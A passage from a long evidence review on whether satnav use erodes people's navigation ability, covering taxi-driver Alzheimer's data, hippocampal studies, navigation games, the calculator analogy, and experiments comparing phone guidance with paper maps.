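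The age column shows why the result is hard to interpret. Alzheimer's usually appears after 65, and many taxi and ambulance drivers died before they could have developed it. Comparing people who died at the same age partly solves this problem, but another remains because Patel and colleagues measured the share of deaths caused by Alzheimer's, not the risk of dying of it. Suppose two groups each have 10,000 people, all the same age, and ten people in each group die of Alzheimer's in a year. If 590 people in the first group die of other causes, Alzheimer's accounts for 1.7% of its deaths. If 990 in the second group do, it accounts for 1.0%, although the risk of dying of Alzheimer's is the same in both. Taxi drivers could therefore have a low share because more of them die of other causes.

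Patel and colleagues have a good reply. A high death rate from other causes would also lower the shares of deaths from vascular dementia and from dementia of unspecified type, and they did not find similarly low shares for those. But this assumes that doctors tell the types of dementia apart equally well for patients in every occupation. If taxi drivers see specialists less often, doctors might record more of their Alzheimer's deaths simply as "dementia", which would lower the Alzheimer's share and raise the unspecified share.

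Selection is a further problem, because people with good spatial memory may be more likely to become taxi drivers and to stay in the job. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study reporting lower Alzheimer’s deaths in certain professions*, the psychiatrist Robert Howard said it was just as likely that such people have more cognitive reserve, meaning that their brains can suffer more damage before symptoms appear. Alzheimer's disease might also influence the choice of job. It starts to change the brain long before doctors can detect symptoms, and in its early stages it can affect how people choose to travel, according to *Characterizing Navigational Changes in Preclinical Alzheimer’s Disease*. Patel and colleagues think that few drivers would have left the job for this reason, since symptoms mostly begin after working age. They say that their findings suggest hypotheses and that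 the study's design cannot show causation.

The death certificates contain no information about satnav use, and most of the taxi drivers had probably spent most of their careers without one. Even if navigating for a living does protect the brain, an ordinary commuter navigates far less. Anupam Jena, one of Patel's co-authors, told Harvard Magazine's *Why Taxi Drivers Don’t Die of Alzheimer’s* (2025) that expecting the same benefit would be like expecting to gain as much from walking half a mile a day as from running six, but he said small differences in how people use the hippocampus might have small effects. Howard called it "premature" to suggest that drivers turn off their satnavs to prevent dementia, and Spiers told *Brain & Life* magazine that there was no evidence yet that using maps instead of GPS lowers the risk.

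### The news reports of August 2026

The claim returned to headlines in August 2026. In *Being Less Dependent On GPS And Learning Your Surroundings*, Chemello (2026) told readers of the car website Jalopnik that learning their surroundings could reduce their likelihood of dying of Alzheimer's. The article was based on Patel and colleagues' 2024 paper, not on a new experiment on map learning, and Chemello discussed that paper by way of an essay by Hatim Sharif, an engineering professor, on the website The Conversation.

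In an essay that Nautilus republished as *Taxi Drivers Rarely Die of Alzheimer’s* (2026), Sharif uses the death certificates and the 2000 taxi study to argue that demanding spatial work may reshape the hippocampus and so protect against the disease. He also cites a 2023 study of more than 22,500 people, in which a machine-learning model used the complexity of the surroundings to predict, with 84% accuracy, which American ZIP codes had higher rates of Alzheimer's. People in places with dense streets and many landmarks were less likely to develop it. A follow-up study linked complex surroundings to larger volume in brain regions used for navigation.

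The ZIP-code work is about where people live, and people in dense neighbourhoods may also walk more, earn more or live closer to a good hospital. Sharif says that nobody has tested whether spatial reasoning on a screen exercises the same brain circuits as finding your way through a city. But he concludes from the 2000 study that practice enlarged the drivers' hippocampi. That study could not establish this, though the 2011 study of trainees comes much closer. *Alzheimer's and Taxi Drivers* (2026), a post on the map blog The Map Room, criticised the essay for drawing causal conclusions that the 2024 data do not support.

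### Brain size and navigation in ordinary people

Arguments that satnavs shrink the hippocampus and so worsen navigation also assume that hippocampal size affects how well ordinary people find their way. *Does hippocampal volume explain performance differences on hippocampal-dependant tasks?* (Clark, Monk and colleagues, 2020) tested this in 217 healthy people aged 20 to 41, excluding taxi drivers, pilots, orienteers and other experts. Its senior researcher was Eleanor Maguire, who led the taxi studies. The study compared hippocampal volume with 25 measures of navigation, memory and imagination, and found little evidence that volume made any difference. An earlier study of 90 people had also found no relationship between volume and navigation. Clark and colleagues attribute many of the positive results in the literature to samples of 20 or 30 people and loose statistical thresholds.

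A brain scan therefore cannot replace a test of how well people navigate unaided. Heavy satnav users could have slightly smaller hippocampi without navigating any worse, or normal hippocampi and still have lost skill. The brain evidence does give a reason to expect that guided people learn less about a place, because Javadi and colleagues' participants seem to have stopped calling up the street network when they were following instructions. But the experimenters did not test afterwards what people had learned from each kind of film.

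The brain evidence gives less support to the case for skill atrophy. The taxi trainees show that years of intense learning can alter an adult's hippocampus, which makes lasting effects of satnav use conceivable. But nobody appears to have scanned people before and after years of satnav use. The closest attempt, a study of people who wore smart glasses for three months, reported changes in brain connectivity. Nor can the scans show whether children who have always had a satnav fail to develop navigation skills, because Javadi's and Clark's participants were all at least 20 and the taxi trainees averaged nearly 40.

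## The view that the ability survives and only its use changes

Tests of navigation, unlike brain scans, can settle whether satnav users navigate worse than other people. Researchers who doubt that satnavs erode ability point to a test of more than 800 people in which heavy users did as well as everyone else. Some philosophers object to the idea of an unaided ability, because people have always found their way with the help of maps, signs and companions. Another argument is that people also expected computers and pocket calculators to weaken the mind, but researchers who looked for the damage have mostly failed to find it.

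### A boat, a map and 817 players

Yavuz, He and colleagues (2024), in *Video gaming, but not reliance on GPS, is associated with spatial navigation*, tested people with Sea Hero Quest, a phone game that about four million people have played. In each level, the player studies a map of waterways and numbered checkpoints, closes it, and then steers a boat to the checkpoints in order from memory. In an earlier study, people who did well on levels of this kind tended to find their way better in the streets of London and Paris.

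The researchers recruited 903 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays research participants. They removed 67 people with unusual combinations of answers and 19 who described their gender as "other", a group too small to analyse. The remaining 817 had an average age of 26. Everyone played a tutorial level, where the goal is in plain sight, and four harder levels. The researchers divided the distance each player travelled on the harder levels by the distance they travelled on the tutorial, because some people are better at steering the game's boat.

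Yavuz and colleagues measured satnav use with Dahmani and Bohbot's reliance questionnaire, leaving out one question that they thought did not measure reliance. They then used a regression to estimate how reliance related to the score while holding age, gender, education, hours on the phone and hours of video games constant. They expected heavy satnav users to do worse, but the coefficient for reliance was −0.02, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.03. A negative coefficient means a shorter route, so if anything the heavy users did very slightly better.

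This null result deserves more weight than most. By the formula applied earlier to the Montreal follow-up, a sample of 817 people gives 80% power to detect a correlation of 0.10, half the size of the typical correlation among the fifty Montreal drivers. The game could also pick up small differences between people. Those who played more video games took shorter routes, but they had no such advantage on the tutorial level, so the difference wasn't just due to familiarity with the controls.

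However, the paper gives conflicting results on gender. In one passage, Yavuz and colleagues report that the link between reliance and performance did not differ significantly between men and women (p = 0.08). In another, they report a significantly stronger link among women (p = 0.03). If the second result is right, the figure near zero may describe only the men, and women who relied heavily on satnavs may have taken slightly longer routes. Even then, the difference would explain less than 1% of the variation in scores.

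The more serious limit is that Sea Hero Quest shows players a map before they set off, whereas the Montreal mazes had no map. The four levels also had very few landmarks. Someone who had lost the habit of looking around would therefore be at little disadvantage. Yavuz and colleagues acknowledge that their task may call on different abilities from the Montreal mazes. Adjusting for the strategies people said they used did not change the results, but they considered the strategy questionnaire too unreliable to include in their main analysis.

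The questionnaire asked about satnav use over the past month, but the erosion view is about loss over years. Participants' reliance scores also varied little around an average of about 3.5 out of 5, so the sample must have included few people who rarely used a satnav. If nearly everyone in their twenties had already lost some ability, comparing heavier users with lighter ones would not reveal that loss.

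So the study is good evidence that satnav users can still read a map, remember it and steer by it. Those skills are a large part of wayfinding, and their survival is hard to explain if satnavs damage navigation across the board. The study leaves open whether heavy users are worse at learning a layout from the ground.

### Skill shared with maps, signs and other people

A more radical objection usually takes as its model Hutchins's sailors, who navigated jointly with their instruments. In *Being Where?*, Mingon, Gillett and Sutton (2026) argue that so many scientists and journalists conclude that satnavs "de-skill" people because most research on navigation looks for the skill inside one person's head.

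Mingon and colleagues write that long before satnavs, human spatial memory was "more of a collage or a patchwork than a detailed map". Chrastil and Warren's hedge-maze experiments, in which people learned a rough network of paths, fit that description. People have always filled the gaps with what their culture taught them, with shared habits, and with the features of the places they lived in, an arrangement Mingon and colleagues call a "wayfinding ecology". Other technologies were changing this arrangement long before satnavs, so Mingon and colleagues attribute any bad effects of persistent satnav use to that longer history and not to the device alone.

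If that is right, how people use a satnav matters more than how much they use it. Some people let it replace all engagement with their surroundings, while others combine it with expertise they already have and can do things they couldn't do before. Mingon and colleagues want designers and users to shape this use deliberately, and they reject both nostalgia and gloom about technology.

This claim is weaker than it may first appear. Mingon and colleagues accept that some users become passive and that some effects on spatial cognition may be negative, but they deny that the effects are inevitable or that the satnav alone explains them. Someone who thinks satnavs erode the ability could agree with all of that and still worry about the passive users, who may be the majority.

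The obvious reply is that a person and a satnav navigate well together only until the satnav stops working. The philosophy behind the argument strengthens this reply. In 1998 Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed that an outside object can be part of someone's thinking, using the example of a man who relies on a notebook. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) explain in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that the proposal applies only to objects that are reliably available, easy to reach and trusted without checking. A phone with a flat battery fails the first condition. By the theory's own standard, the person has then lost whatever part of the skill was in the phone and has to navigate with what is left.

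A defender of this view can answer that someone whose phone dies in the middle of a town still has street signs, a map at the bus stop and people to ask. A virtual maze has none of these, so a poor score there may exaggerate how lost someone would be in practice. This argument works in Zurich, but it works badly for a traveller in northern Canada whose device breaks on the ice.

This argument is also less reassuring if part of the skill lies in companions and customs, because a whole community can then lose it. Passers-by who follow satnavs themselves, for example, may be less able to give directions, and a test of individual drivers would not detect that kind of loss. O'Connor, in *GPS gives directions, but what does it take away?*, describes a talk by Nāʻālehu Anthony, a crew member of the Hōkūleʻa, a Hawaiian voyaging canoe that sails by traditional methods. Anthony held up a smartphone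 and told the audience it could "co-opt 3,000 years of knowledge by pressing a button".

### Computers and the ageing mind

People now around seventy were the first to take up computers, mobile phones and the internet as adults. According to the "digital dementia" hypothesis, a lifetime of using digital devices damages the mind, so the damage ought to be showing in this generation. The rival "technological reserve" hypothesis is that using the devices encourages behaviour that preserves the mind. *A meta-analysis of technology use and cognitive aging* (Benge and Scullin, 2025) tested the two by pooling 57 studies of 411,430 people over fifty.

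Benge and Scullin found that people who used digital technology had lower odds of cognitive impairment, with an odds ratio of 0.42 (interval 0.35 to 0.52). Odds are the number of people with a condition divided by the number without it. If 20 in every 100 non-users were impaired, a ratio of 0.42 would mean that between 9 and 10 in every 100 users were. In the studies that followed people over time (6.2 years on average), users declined at about three-quarters of the rate of non-users. Both results held after Benge and Scullin took account of wealth, education, health and mentally demanding activities.

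In a policy brief, *Does Use of Digital Technologies Help or Harm Cognition among Older Adults?*, Benge and Scullin (2026) add that none of the 57 studies showed a higher risk of dementia among users, and that technology "likely supports cognitive health". The second claim goes further than the journal article, which calls for more research on whether technology use affects cognition or the reverse. A failing memory may lead people to give up computers, and Benge warns in Scientific American's *Tech Use Isn’t Driving Dementia in Older Adults* that "correlation is not causation".

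The supplement to *A meta-analysis of technology use and cognitive aging* contains several hints that the cause does run partly from the mind to the machine:

- Of the 54 studies that supplied an odds ratio, 37 measured people only once, and in more than twenty the ratio was not adjusted for age, education or anything else.
- Kaye and colleagues (2014) used software to track how much older people used their computers. At first, people with mild cognitive impairment used theirs as much as healthy people did, but their use fell over time.
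- Roberts and colleagues (2015) found that using a computer in late life went with about half the risk of later impairment (a hazard ratio of 0.47). Using one in midlife made no difference (1.02). A real protective effect should presumably build up over decades, whereas early decline would mostly reduce use late in life.
- In a randomised trial of 191 people, Slegers and colleagues (2009) found that a programme to bring them online had no effect on their cognitive scores.

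In a European survey that followed people over several years, internet use predicted later cognition more consistently than cognition predicted later internet use. Davide Bruno, a psychologist quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to meta-analysis on digital technology use and cognitive aging*, suggested that genes might explain both a resilient mind and ease with technology.

None of this restores support for the idea of digital dementia. The trial gives no reason to think that computers protect the mind, but it shows no harm either, and the sceptics' argument depends only on there being no harm.

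### Why a healthy mind can still lose a skill

Benge and Scullin's result is a poor defence of satnavs because the studies they pooled did not test whether people could find their way. Those studies covered computers, the internet, phones and social media, and none looked at satnavs separately. The outcomes were mostly short screening tests, word recall, attention tasks and diagnoses of dementia. A person can remember a list of words, know the date and count backwards by sevens but still be unable to walk back to the station.

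The devices that take over a particular task can also improve general cognition. In *Digital Dementia* (2025), a Baylor University press release, Scullin explained that computers are hard work for people who first met them in middle age, because the software keeps changing, and that the frustration may be a sign of mental exercise. A woman of seventy might get plenty of exercise from learning to use her phone while no longer practising route planning. Benge and Scullin would count the combined effect, which could hide the loss in one skill. The neuroscientist Chiara Scarampi told Scientific American that offloading to reminders or GPS can free the mind for more complex tasks. That may be true of the person as a whole and still leave wayfinding unpractised.

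Doctors diagnose dementia partly by whether someone can still manage daily life. Baylor University lists GPS among the tools that let older people stay independent while their cognition declines, and Benge and Scullin call such support digital scaffolding. A satnav can therefore delay a diagnosis without preserving any navigation skill. The delay is a real benefit, but the person has in effect been assessed with the satnav's help. Delayed diagnoses can't explain the whole result, since 42 of the 54 studies used cognitive tests and only 12 used diagnoses.

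The meta-analysis also provides no evidence about people who never acquired a skill. Its subjects grew up without the technology, as BBC Science Focus' *Here's the truth about your 'digital dementia' risk* points out, so they learned any navigation skills they have before they owned a satnav.

Benge and Scullin's work does weaken the most alarming version of the erosion view, in which underusing the hippocampus brings on dementia. For that version to be true, satnavs would have to do harm that phones and computers have not visibly done, even though many people use those devices for directions, among other things.

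### Calculators

Arithmetic is a better comparison because it is a specific skill, a calculator takes over a specific part of it, and researchers have tested it many times without the calculator. Margondai and colleagues cite two meta-analyses, one from 1986 covering 79 classroom studies and one from 2003 covering 54, which found that calculators improved pupils' calculating and problem-solving skills. The second followed a doctoral thesis by Ellington (2000), *Effects of hand-held calculators on precollege students in mathematics classes*, which combined 53 studies.

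Hodgen, Foster and colleagues (2018) reviewed the evidence in *Improving Mathematics in Key Stages Two and Three* for the Education Endowment Foundation, an English charity that assesses teaching methods. According to a passage of the review quoted in the Research School Network's *From soundbite to sound practice*, there is strong evidence that using calculators helps pupils calculate without them. Pupils taught with calculators also tend to use them less, and more effectively.

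The calculator findings depend on teachers building the calculator into lessons on mental and written arithmetic. The Education Endowment Foundation's *EEF publishes new review of evidence on Maths teaching* advises that primary pupils should use calculators regularly but not every day, while secondary pupils should have freer access so that they can learn when not to use one. The children in these studies kept practising arithmetic, whereas satnav users hardly ever get lessons in wayfinding. The calculator research shows that people can use a tool alongside practice without harm, but a driver who follows instructions every day for ten years has mostly stopped practising.

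Turn-by-turn guidance also takes over more of the work than a calculator does. A pupil with a calculator still has to decide whether to multiply or divide. The guidance makes the equivalent decision by choosing the route, as well as tracking the user's position. A satnav that showed only a dot on a map would be closer to a calculator.

*GPS Making People Worse Navigators* (2019), a post by the RNT Foundation, which campaigns for backups to GPS, raises another objection. It argues that an enemy state, a solar storm or an accident could take away satellite signals everywhere at once, which is unlikely to happen to calculators. That makes dependence on satnavs riskier, but it has no bearing on whether the skill declines.

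### Predictions that would separate the views

Most existing results fit more than one view, and the views come apart only when researchers change the conditions of the test.

| Sceptical view | What it predicts | What the erosion view predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy users keep the ability | In a new place without a map, heavy users do as well as light users once someone tells them to look around. | Heavy users still do worse when they are trying, and the gap grows with years of use. |
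| Skill belongs to the person with their tools | The manner of use matters more than the hours, and heavy users cope when the satnav fails but signs, maps and other people remain. | More hours of following instructions bring more decline, and heavy users cope worse even with signs and other people to help. |
| Satnavs will follow the pattern of earlier tools | Young adults who grew up with satnavs navigate unaided as well as earlier generations did at the same age. | Young adults who grew up with satnavs navigate worse than earlier generations did at the same age. |

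Yavuz and colleagues' result partly supports the prediction in the first row, since it shows no gap between heavy and light satnav users when they have a map to study. A fairer test would put both groups in an unfamiliar district with no map and tell half of each group beforehand that they will have to find their own way back. If the warning closed the gap, the heavy users had kept the ability and were only out of the habit of using it.

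Testing the prediction about generations requires scores on the same test from people of the same age in different years. Sea Hero Quest already has scores from millions of players, so researchers could give the same levels to new groups of twenty-year-olds and compare their scores with those of the original players at that age. They would have to allow for how much each generation plays video games, since Yavuz and colleagues found that performance was related to video game playing but not to reliance on satnavs.

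## Whether people learn less about a place when they are guided through it

Researchers do not seem to have run those tests of ability yet, but for about twenty years they have been testing the milder claim that people learn less about a particular place when a device guides them through it. Most results support the claim, but what people miss, and how much, depends heavily on the device. In one recent experiment, walkers with a map on a tablet learned some things better than walkers without one.

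### From zoo tours to smartphones

Some of the earliest evidence comes from a poster that the psychologist Stefan Münzer presented in 2005. *Navigation Assistance and Spatial Learning* (Nova, 2006) describes the study, in which 64 people toured a zoo with a handheld computer. The device gave directions in one of four ways: spoken turns, spoken turns with some context, a path drawn on the screen, or a fragment of the zoo's map. Afterwards the participants looked at pictures of junctions and said which way to go.

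Münzer, Zimmer and colleagues (2006), in *Computer-assisted navigation and the acquisition of route and survey knowledge*, compared computer guidance with an ordinary map. Löwen, Krukar and Schwering (2019) report in *Spatial Learning with Orientation Maps* that the map users learned both the route and the layout well, although learning was not their task. According to Ishikawa and Takahashi in *Relationships between Methods for Presenting Information on Navigation Tools*, people with the handheld computers remembered where the junctions were, and which way to turn at them, less well than the map users.

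Toru Ishikawa, whose later study of in-car satnavs supports Dahmani and Bohbot, worked with three colleagues on a similar comparison in a city. Jarrett (2008) reports in *Don't ditch your paper maps just yet* that they asked 66 people to walk to six places along routes of roughly 145 to 300 metres, each with three turns. Twenty-two used a phone with GPS and 23 used an A4 paper map. A researcher led the other 21 along the routes, then had them find the way on their own. The phone users walked further and more slowly than the map users and stopped more often, and the sketches they drew afterwards showed less knowledge of the routes. The people led by a researcher arrived fastest and stopped least.

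That experiment doesn't compare learning fairly, because the people who followed a researcher had already walked each route once, while everyone else was seeing it for the first time. Ishikawa's group also suspected that the phone users were held back by unfamiliar technology, which would matter much less now. Their other two explanations still apply. The small screen could not always show the user's position and the destination together, and a display that keeps updating encourages people to look down at it.

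Phones have improved since 2008, but Sugimoto, Kusumi and colleagues (2021), in *Online mobile map effect*, found a similar loss with Google Maps. They took 20 young adults to a residential part of Kyoto that none of them had visited. Each person walked one route of about a kilometre with a phone and another with a paper map, then had to walk each one back without any aid. The researchers had not warned them about the return walk. They scored accuracy by comparing the length of the correct route, L, with the distance the person walked, W:

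accuracy = L / √(L × W)

Someone who retraces the route without mistakes scores 1, and someone who walks 1,210 metres to retrace a 1,000-metre route scores 0.91. People retraced the route less accurately when they had learned it with the phone, but they were not significantly less confident or more anxious about it. Sugimoto and colleagues conclude that phone users do not notice what they have failed to learn. The study had only 20 people, though, so finding no significant difference in confidence is weak evidence for that conclusion.

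The researchers in Kyoto did not let walkers use the phones' turn-by-turn instructions. The phone map and the paper map both showed the route, so walkers did not have to plan it. The paper map differed mainly in being larger and more detailed, and in not showing the walker's position. Guidance can therefore reduce learning even when it does much less for the user than an ordinary satnav.

### Eyes on the screen

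Researchers have proposed three main reasons why guided people learn less. The screen may draw their attention away from the street, they may have no decisions to make, or the screen may be too small to show much of the area at once. A satnav usually differs from a paper map in all three ways, so separating the causes takes more careful experiments than comparing the two.

Holly Taylor, a psychologist at Tufts University, favours the attention explanation. In an interview for Tufts Now's *Dumb and Dumber, Thanks to GPS* (2014), she described experiments in which each person worked both with and without a navigational aid. With the aid, people were worse at pointing from one landmark to another and at drawing a map. Taylor's group compared each person with themselves, so differences in spatial ability between people cannot explain the result.

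Taylor, her doctoral student Aaron Gardony and colleagues then tested the explanation directly. People moved through virtual towns with or without an aid, and with or without something else dividing their attention. Distraction and the aid each impaired memory of the towns, but the aid did no additional harm when people were already distracted. This suggests that the aid was itself a distraction, because if it had impaired memory in some unrelated way, such as by sparing people decisions, its harm should have added to the harm from distraction. However, distracted people may have remembered so little that the aid could not reduce their memory much further, which would also explain the result.

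Hejtmánek, Oravcová and colleagues (2018), in *Spatial knowledge impairment after GPS guided navigation*, tracked people's eyes as they found their way through a virtual town. Those who looked longer at the satnav-like map had less accurate knowledge of the town and took longer paths when they had to navigate without it. Differences in cognitive skills did not explain this. But participants chose how much to look at the map, and the less confident navigators looked more. Some of them may have been learning the town badly for other reasons and turned to the map for help.

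If looking at a screen is the problem, spoken directions should do less harm. Liu, Zhang and Sun (2025), in *Navigating by Design*, tested this with 75 students in a driving simulator. The participants came from the top and bottom fifths of 708 students who had answered a sense-of-direction questionnaire. Each drove an eight-kilometre route twice, following arrows on a screen, spoken instructions or both, then drove it again with no guidance. The route had nine junctions where the driver had to turn and sixteen where the road went straight on.

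Drivers who had heard spoken instructions made more correct choices at the nine turns and remembered the order of scenes along the route better. They benefited whether they rated their sense of direction as good or poor. *Multisensory GPS impact on spatial representation*, which used a virtual-reality driving game, similarly found that visual-only guidance made people less accurate at driving to a target.

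Spoken instructions left Liu's drivers with no more decisions than the arrows did, so the difference must come from how they received the information. But drivers with spoken guidance were no better at recognising scenes they had passed, where being free to look around ought to help most. This is some evidence against the attention explanation, though the groups had only about 25 people each, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. It also had no unguided group, so it cannot show whether spoken directions are harmless or just less harmful than arrows.

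### Decisions and the size of the map

A car passenger can watch the whole journey and still be unable to drive the route the next day. The passenger neither chooses the route nor steers, so this example doesn't show which of the two matters for learning. Bakdash (2020), in *Guided Navigation Impairs Spatial Knowledge*, describes an experiment that separated choosing the route from controlling the vehicle. In their review of earlier work by Bakdash and two colleagues, Sugimoto and colleagues report the conclusion that people need to make decisions to learn a layout, and that controlling their own movement is not enough.

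Ishikawa and Takahashi tried to separate the effect of making decisions from the effect of screen size. They had 24 students walk three routes of 760 to 1,060 metres in Aoyama, a shopping district in Tokyo, with a different aid on each. The aids were a phone that showed the shortest route, a phone that showed only an arrow towards the goal and left the user to choose the streets, and a paper map that marked the start and goal but no route. The researchers told the students they could go any way they liked.

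When the phone showed a route, students mostly followed it. When it showed an arrow, their routes varied as much as they did with the paper map, so they were choosing their own way. Afterwards, the researchers showed them photographs and asked which scenes they had passed. They remembered scenes best with the paper map and significantly worse with the phone that showed the route. Despite the choices they had made, they remembered scenes no better with the arrow than with the route. They also spent more time looking at the arrow than at the paper map.

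In a further experiment, Ishikawa and Takahashi put a map of the whole route on the phone, and much of the paper map's advantage disappeared, so small size seems to be part of the problem. An earlier abstract, Takahashi and Ishikawa's *Methods for Presenting Destinations in Pedestrian Tourist Navigation*, reports that people remembered scenes better when they saw a map of the whole route and its surroundings than when they saw only part of it. It also reports that people with a poor sense of direction tended to walk further when they had only an arrow to follow.

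The Tokyo results suggest that having to choose streets doesn't by itself make people notice what is on them. This is compatible with Bakdash's conclusion, because remembering how a street looks is different from knowing how the streets fit together. A person could learn more of the layout by planning a route but still miss the shop fronts because the plan is on a screen. But the Tokyo test was coarse, because each student saw an average of only seven photographs of scenes they had passed. Brügger and colleagues' comparison of four satnavs is better evidence that the design matters.

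### Three visits in a week

Most of these experiments tested people after one or two trips, but people often use a satnav repeatedly in the same area. Ying, Hilton and Fabrikant (2026), in *Do mobile maps help or hinder?*, followed the 45 Zurich walkers described earlier through all three of their visits. They registered the design in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. Each person walked one route with a tablet map and a different route without a map, following an experimenter. At the end of each route they walked back without help, and the experimenter called them back if they took a wrong turn. Then they took tests on the buildings, turns, directions and distances.

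With the map, people made fewer mistakes on the walk back and pointed more accurately towards buildings, but they seemed to learn the buildings more slowly on the first visit. The two conditions did not differ in how well people recalled the turns or estimated distances. Their knowledge of buildings, turns and layout grew over the week whether or not they had a map.

The scores from the map condition, which Ying and colleagues had published separately, show how quickly people learned. The score, d′, measures how well people told buildings on the route from unfamiliar ones, by comparing how often they correctly said they had seen a building with how often they said so wrongly. A score of 0 is no better than guessing. A person with no bias towards yes or no would get about 63% of the photographs right with a d′ of 0.69, and about 79% with a d′ of 1.62.

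| Test, with the tablet map | Visit 1 | Visit 2 | Visit 3 | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising buildings (d′) | 0.69 | 1.17 | 1.62 | 0 |
| Recalling turns | 54% | 62% | 67% | 33% |
| Average error in direction | 51° | 42° | 39° | 90° |
| Average error in distance | 126 m | 111 m | 92 m | not known |

People also looked at the map less as they learned. Ying, Hilton and colleagues (2025), in *From maps in the head to maps in the hand*, analysed eye-tracking data from 30 of the walkers. On average they looked at the map 214 times on the first visit, 130 on the second and 101 on the third, though the last drop was not statistically significant. By the third visit they were checking it mostly as they approached junctions. So they did not rely entirely on the tablet, although they could have watched the dot all the way every time.

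This is the best evidence that a satnav-style map can help people learn, but it doesn't show that guidance is better than finding one's own way. The people without a map were following somebody, so they had no more decisions to make than the people with one, and the experiment shows only what a map adds when someone else has chosen the route. It also seems to reverse the 2008 result, where people who had followed a researcher did better than phone users. One likely reason is that the map was on a ten-inch tablet, which can show the whole route with the streets around it, and the walkers could zoom out to see how it all fitted together.

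The walkers may have pointed well because they remembered the map on the tablet rather than the neighbourhood. Ying and colleagues think this unlikely, because people who know a place only from a map tend to be poor at pointing from where they stand in it, as the walkers had to do. They think the walkers probably combined the map with what they saw, but acknowledge that their data cannot settle the question.

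The conditions also made learning easier than everyday use does. The walkers knew that a test was coming, and the return walk let everyone practise without help first. By the last test, a participant had covered each route six times, three of them unaided. Someone who follows a phone to the dentist and back is guided both ways and expects no test. For that person, the early disadvantage in learning buildings might last longer or never disappear.

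### After two years

Even a single guided walk can leave a lasting memory. In *Long-Term Landmark and Route Memory Retention*, Kapaj, Hilton and Fabrikant (2024) invited back 46 people who had once followed a one-kilometre route in Zurich on a mobile map that showed ten buildings at junctions as three-dimensional drawings. Twenty-five returned, on average 725 days after the walk. In an office, they looked at photographs of thirty buildings, ten of which had not been on the route, then said which way they had turned at each of the ten junctions.

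The 25 participants recognised fewer buildings than they had two years earlier but still did better than chance. Their memory for the turns had not declined significantly. Six had been back to the route in the meantime, which may have helped. *Lost or lasting?*, a fuller analysis of the two-year data, found that several kinds of knowledge had declined but remained above chance. People who relied more on satnavs had poorer memory for distances. Otherwise, neither reliance on satnavs nor spatial ability predicted how much people forgot.

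Kapaj and colleagues had no group who walked the route without a map, so their study cannot show whether guided people forget faster. The tests taken straight after the original walk, which ordinary satnav users don't get, may also have helped people remember it. Corazzini, Thinus-Blanc and colleagues (2008), in *Differentiated forgetting rates of spatial knowledge in humans*, taught people a virtual environment and tested one group four times, after five minutes, a week, a month and three months, and that group's scores stayed steady.

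In these experiments, the effect of guidance depends on the kind of knowledge tested. Guidance most consistently weakens memory for how a place looks, which was worse with a small phone screen in Tokyo and, on the first visit, even with a large tablet in Zurich. People learn the turns less well when they follow a phone map or on-screen arrows, but spoken instructions do less harm and a tablet map did none. They learn the layout less well with step-by-step guidance, but better when they can see the whole route on a large map. The only loss with the tablet faded within a week of repeated visits. It is unknown how long the losses from ordinary turn-by-turn guidance last, because the long studies did not compare it with unaided wayfinding.

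### Why learning less is not losing the ability

Several of these experiments include results that count against treating them as proof of skill loss. The 20 people in Kyoto learned a route better with a paper map than with a phone, and they used both in the same session. Ishikawa and Takahashi's students remembered more of Aoyama when they swapped the phone for paper, and Taylor's participants also did better without the aid. An ability that had disappeared could not come back in the few minutes it takes to change maps, so the device changed how much of the ability people used on that walk.

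Someone who, over ten years, had lost a third of their ability to learn a place would still learn more from a paper map than from a phone, so comparing the two would not reveal the loss. To detect it, researchers have to compare how well people with different histories of satnav use learn a new place.

In *How Do In-Car Navigation Aids Impair Expert Navigators' Spatial Learning Ability?*, Ying, Dong and Fabrikant (2024) studied 24 experienced male taxi drivers in Beijing, where drivers already used satnavs extensively. The drivers watched a video of a drive through an unfamiliar urban area and had to follow the route. The researchers tracked their eyes and recorded their brain activity with electrodes on the scalp to estimate their mental effort.

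Drivers who depended more on satnavs did worse on tests of what they had learned. They looked at the scene in much the same way as other drivers, but seemed to have more trouble committing what they saw to memory. They also showed signs of greater mental effort, especially between junctions. Taylor describes a different problem, in which a screen takes attention away from the street.

Ying, Dong and Fabrikant interpret this as damage from long-term satnav use. Because the place was new to everyone, the result is closer to evidence of a lost ability than anything in the experiments on phones and paper maps. But they tested the drivers only once, and drivers who had always found new areas hard to learn may have come to rely on satnavs for that reason. By the formula applied to the Montreal follow-up, a study of 24 people can reliably detect only correlations of about 0.54 or more, so its estimate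 of any effect is likely to be too large. Pooling many such comparisons would give a steadier estimate, but would not show whether the satnav use or the difficulty learning new areas came first.

In *Habitual Use of Navigation Systems Impairs Spatial Learning Depending on Navigation Strategy* (2026), Ying, Hilton and Fabrikant related the same 45 Zurich walkers' everyday use of navigation systems to what they had learned. Heavier users learned less about the layout of the route they walked with the tablet, but habitual use made no detectable difference on the route where they followed an experimenter. Heavy users may have developed a habit of using maps in a way that teaches them little, perhaps by watching the dot and ignoring the streets around it. If years of satnav use had weakened their general ability to learn layouts, they should have done worse on both routes.

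The findings on turns were less clear, because heavier users learned the route less well only if they also reported navigating by a map-based strategy. With 45 people, five tests and several possible combinations of strategy and condition, a few such patterns could arise by chance. The difference between the two routes needs to be replicated in a larger group, preferably one that includes both people who find their own way and people who follow an experimenter.

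## Whether satnavs cause poor navigation or poor navigators use satnavs

Miola and colleagues screened 598 records for studies of satnav use and navigation, found 23 that met their criteria, and got enough figures from 18 to combine in a meta-analysis. A negative correlation in the table means that people who used a satnav, or used it more, did worse.

| Outcome | Pooled correlation | 95% interval | Shared variation | Usual measure |
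|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental knowledge | −0.18 | −0.28 to −0.08 | 3% | Pointing to places or drawing a map |
| Sense of direction | −0.25 | −0.39 to −0.12 | 6% | Questionnaire |
| Wayfinding | 0.07 | −0.28 to 0.41 | 0.5% | Reaching a destination, usually with the satnav on |

These relationships are weak on average and vary widely between studies. Miola and colleagues estimated that the true correlation would lie between about −0.4 and 0.1 in most studies of environmental knowledge, and between about −0.65 and 0.7 in most studies of wayfinding.

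The −0.18 combines evidence on two claims. Six of the eleven studies of environmental knowledge were experiments that gave some people a satnav and others a map, a compass, directions from other people or no help. They tested whether people learn less about a particular place when a satnav guides them. Satnav users did worse in two, better in two and about the same in two. Neither favourable result is strong. In one experiment, people could still use the satnav while they pointed to places. In the other, satnav users drew more paths than people who had asked for directions, but no more landmarks.

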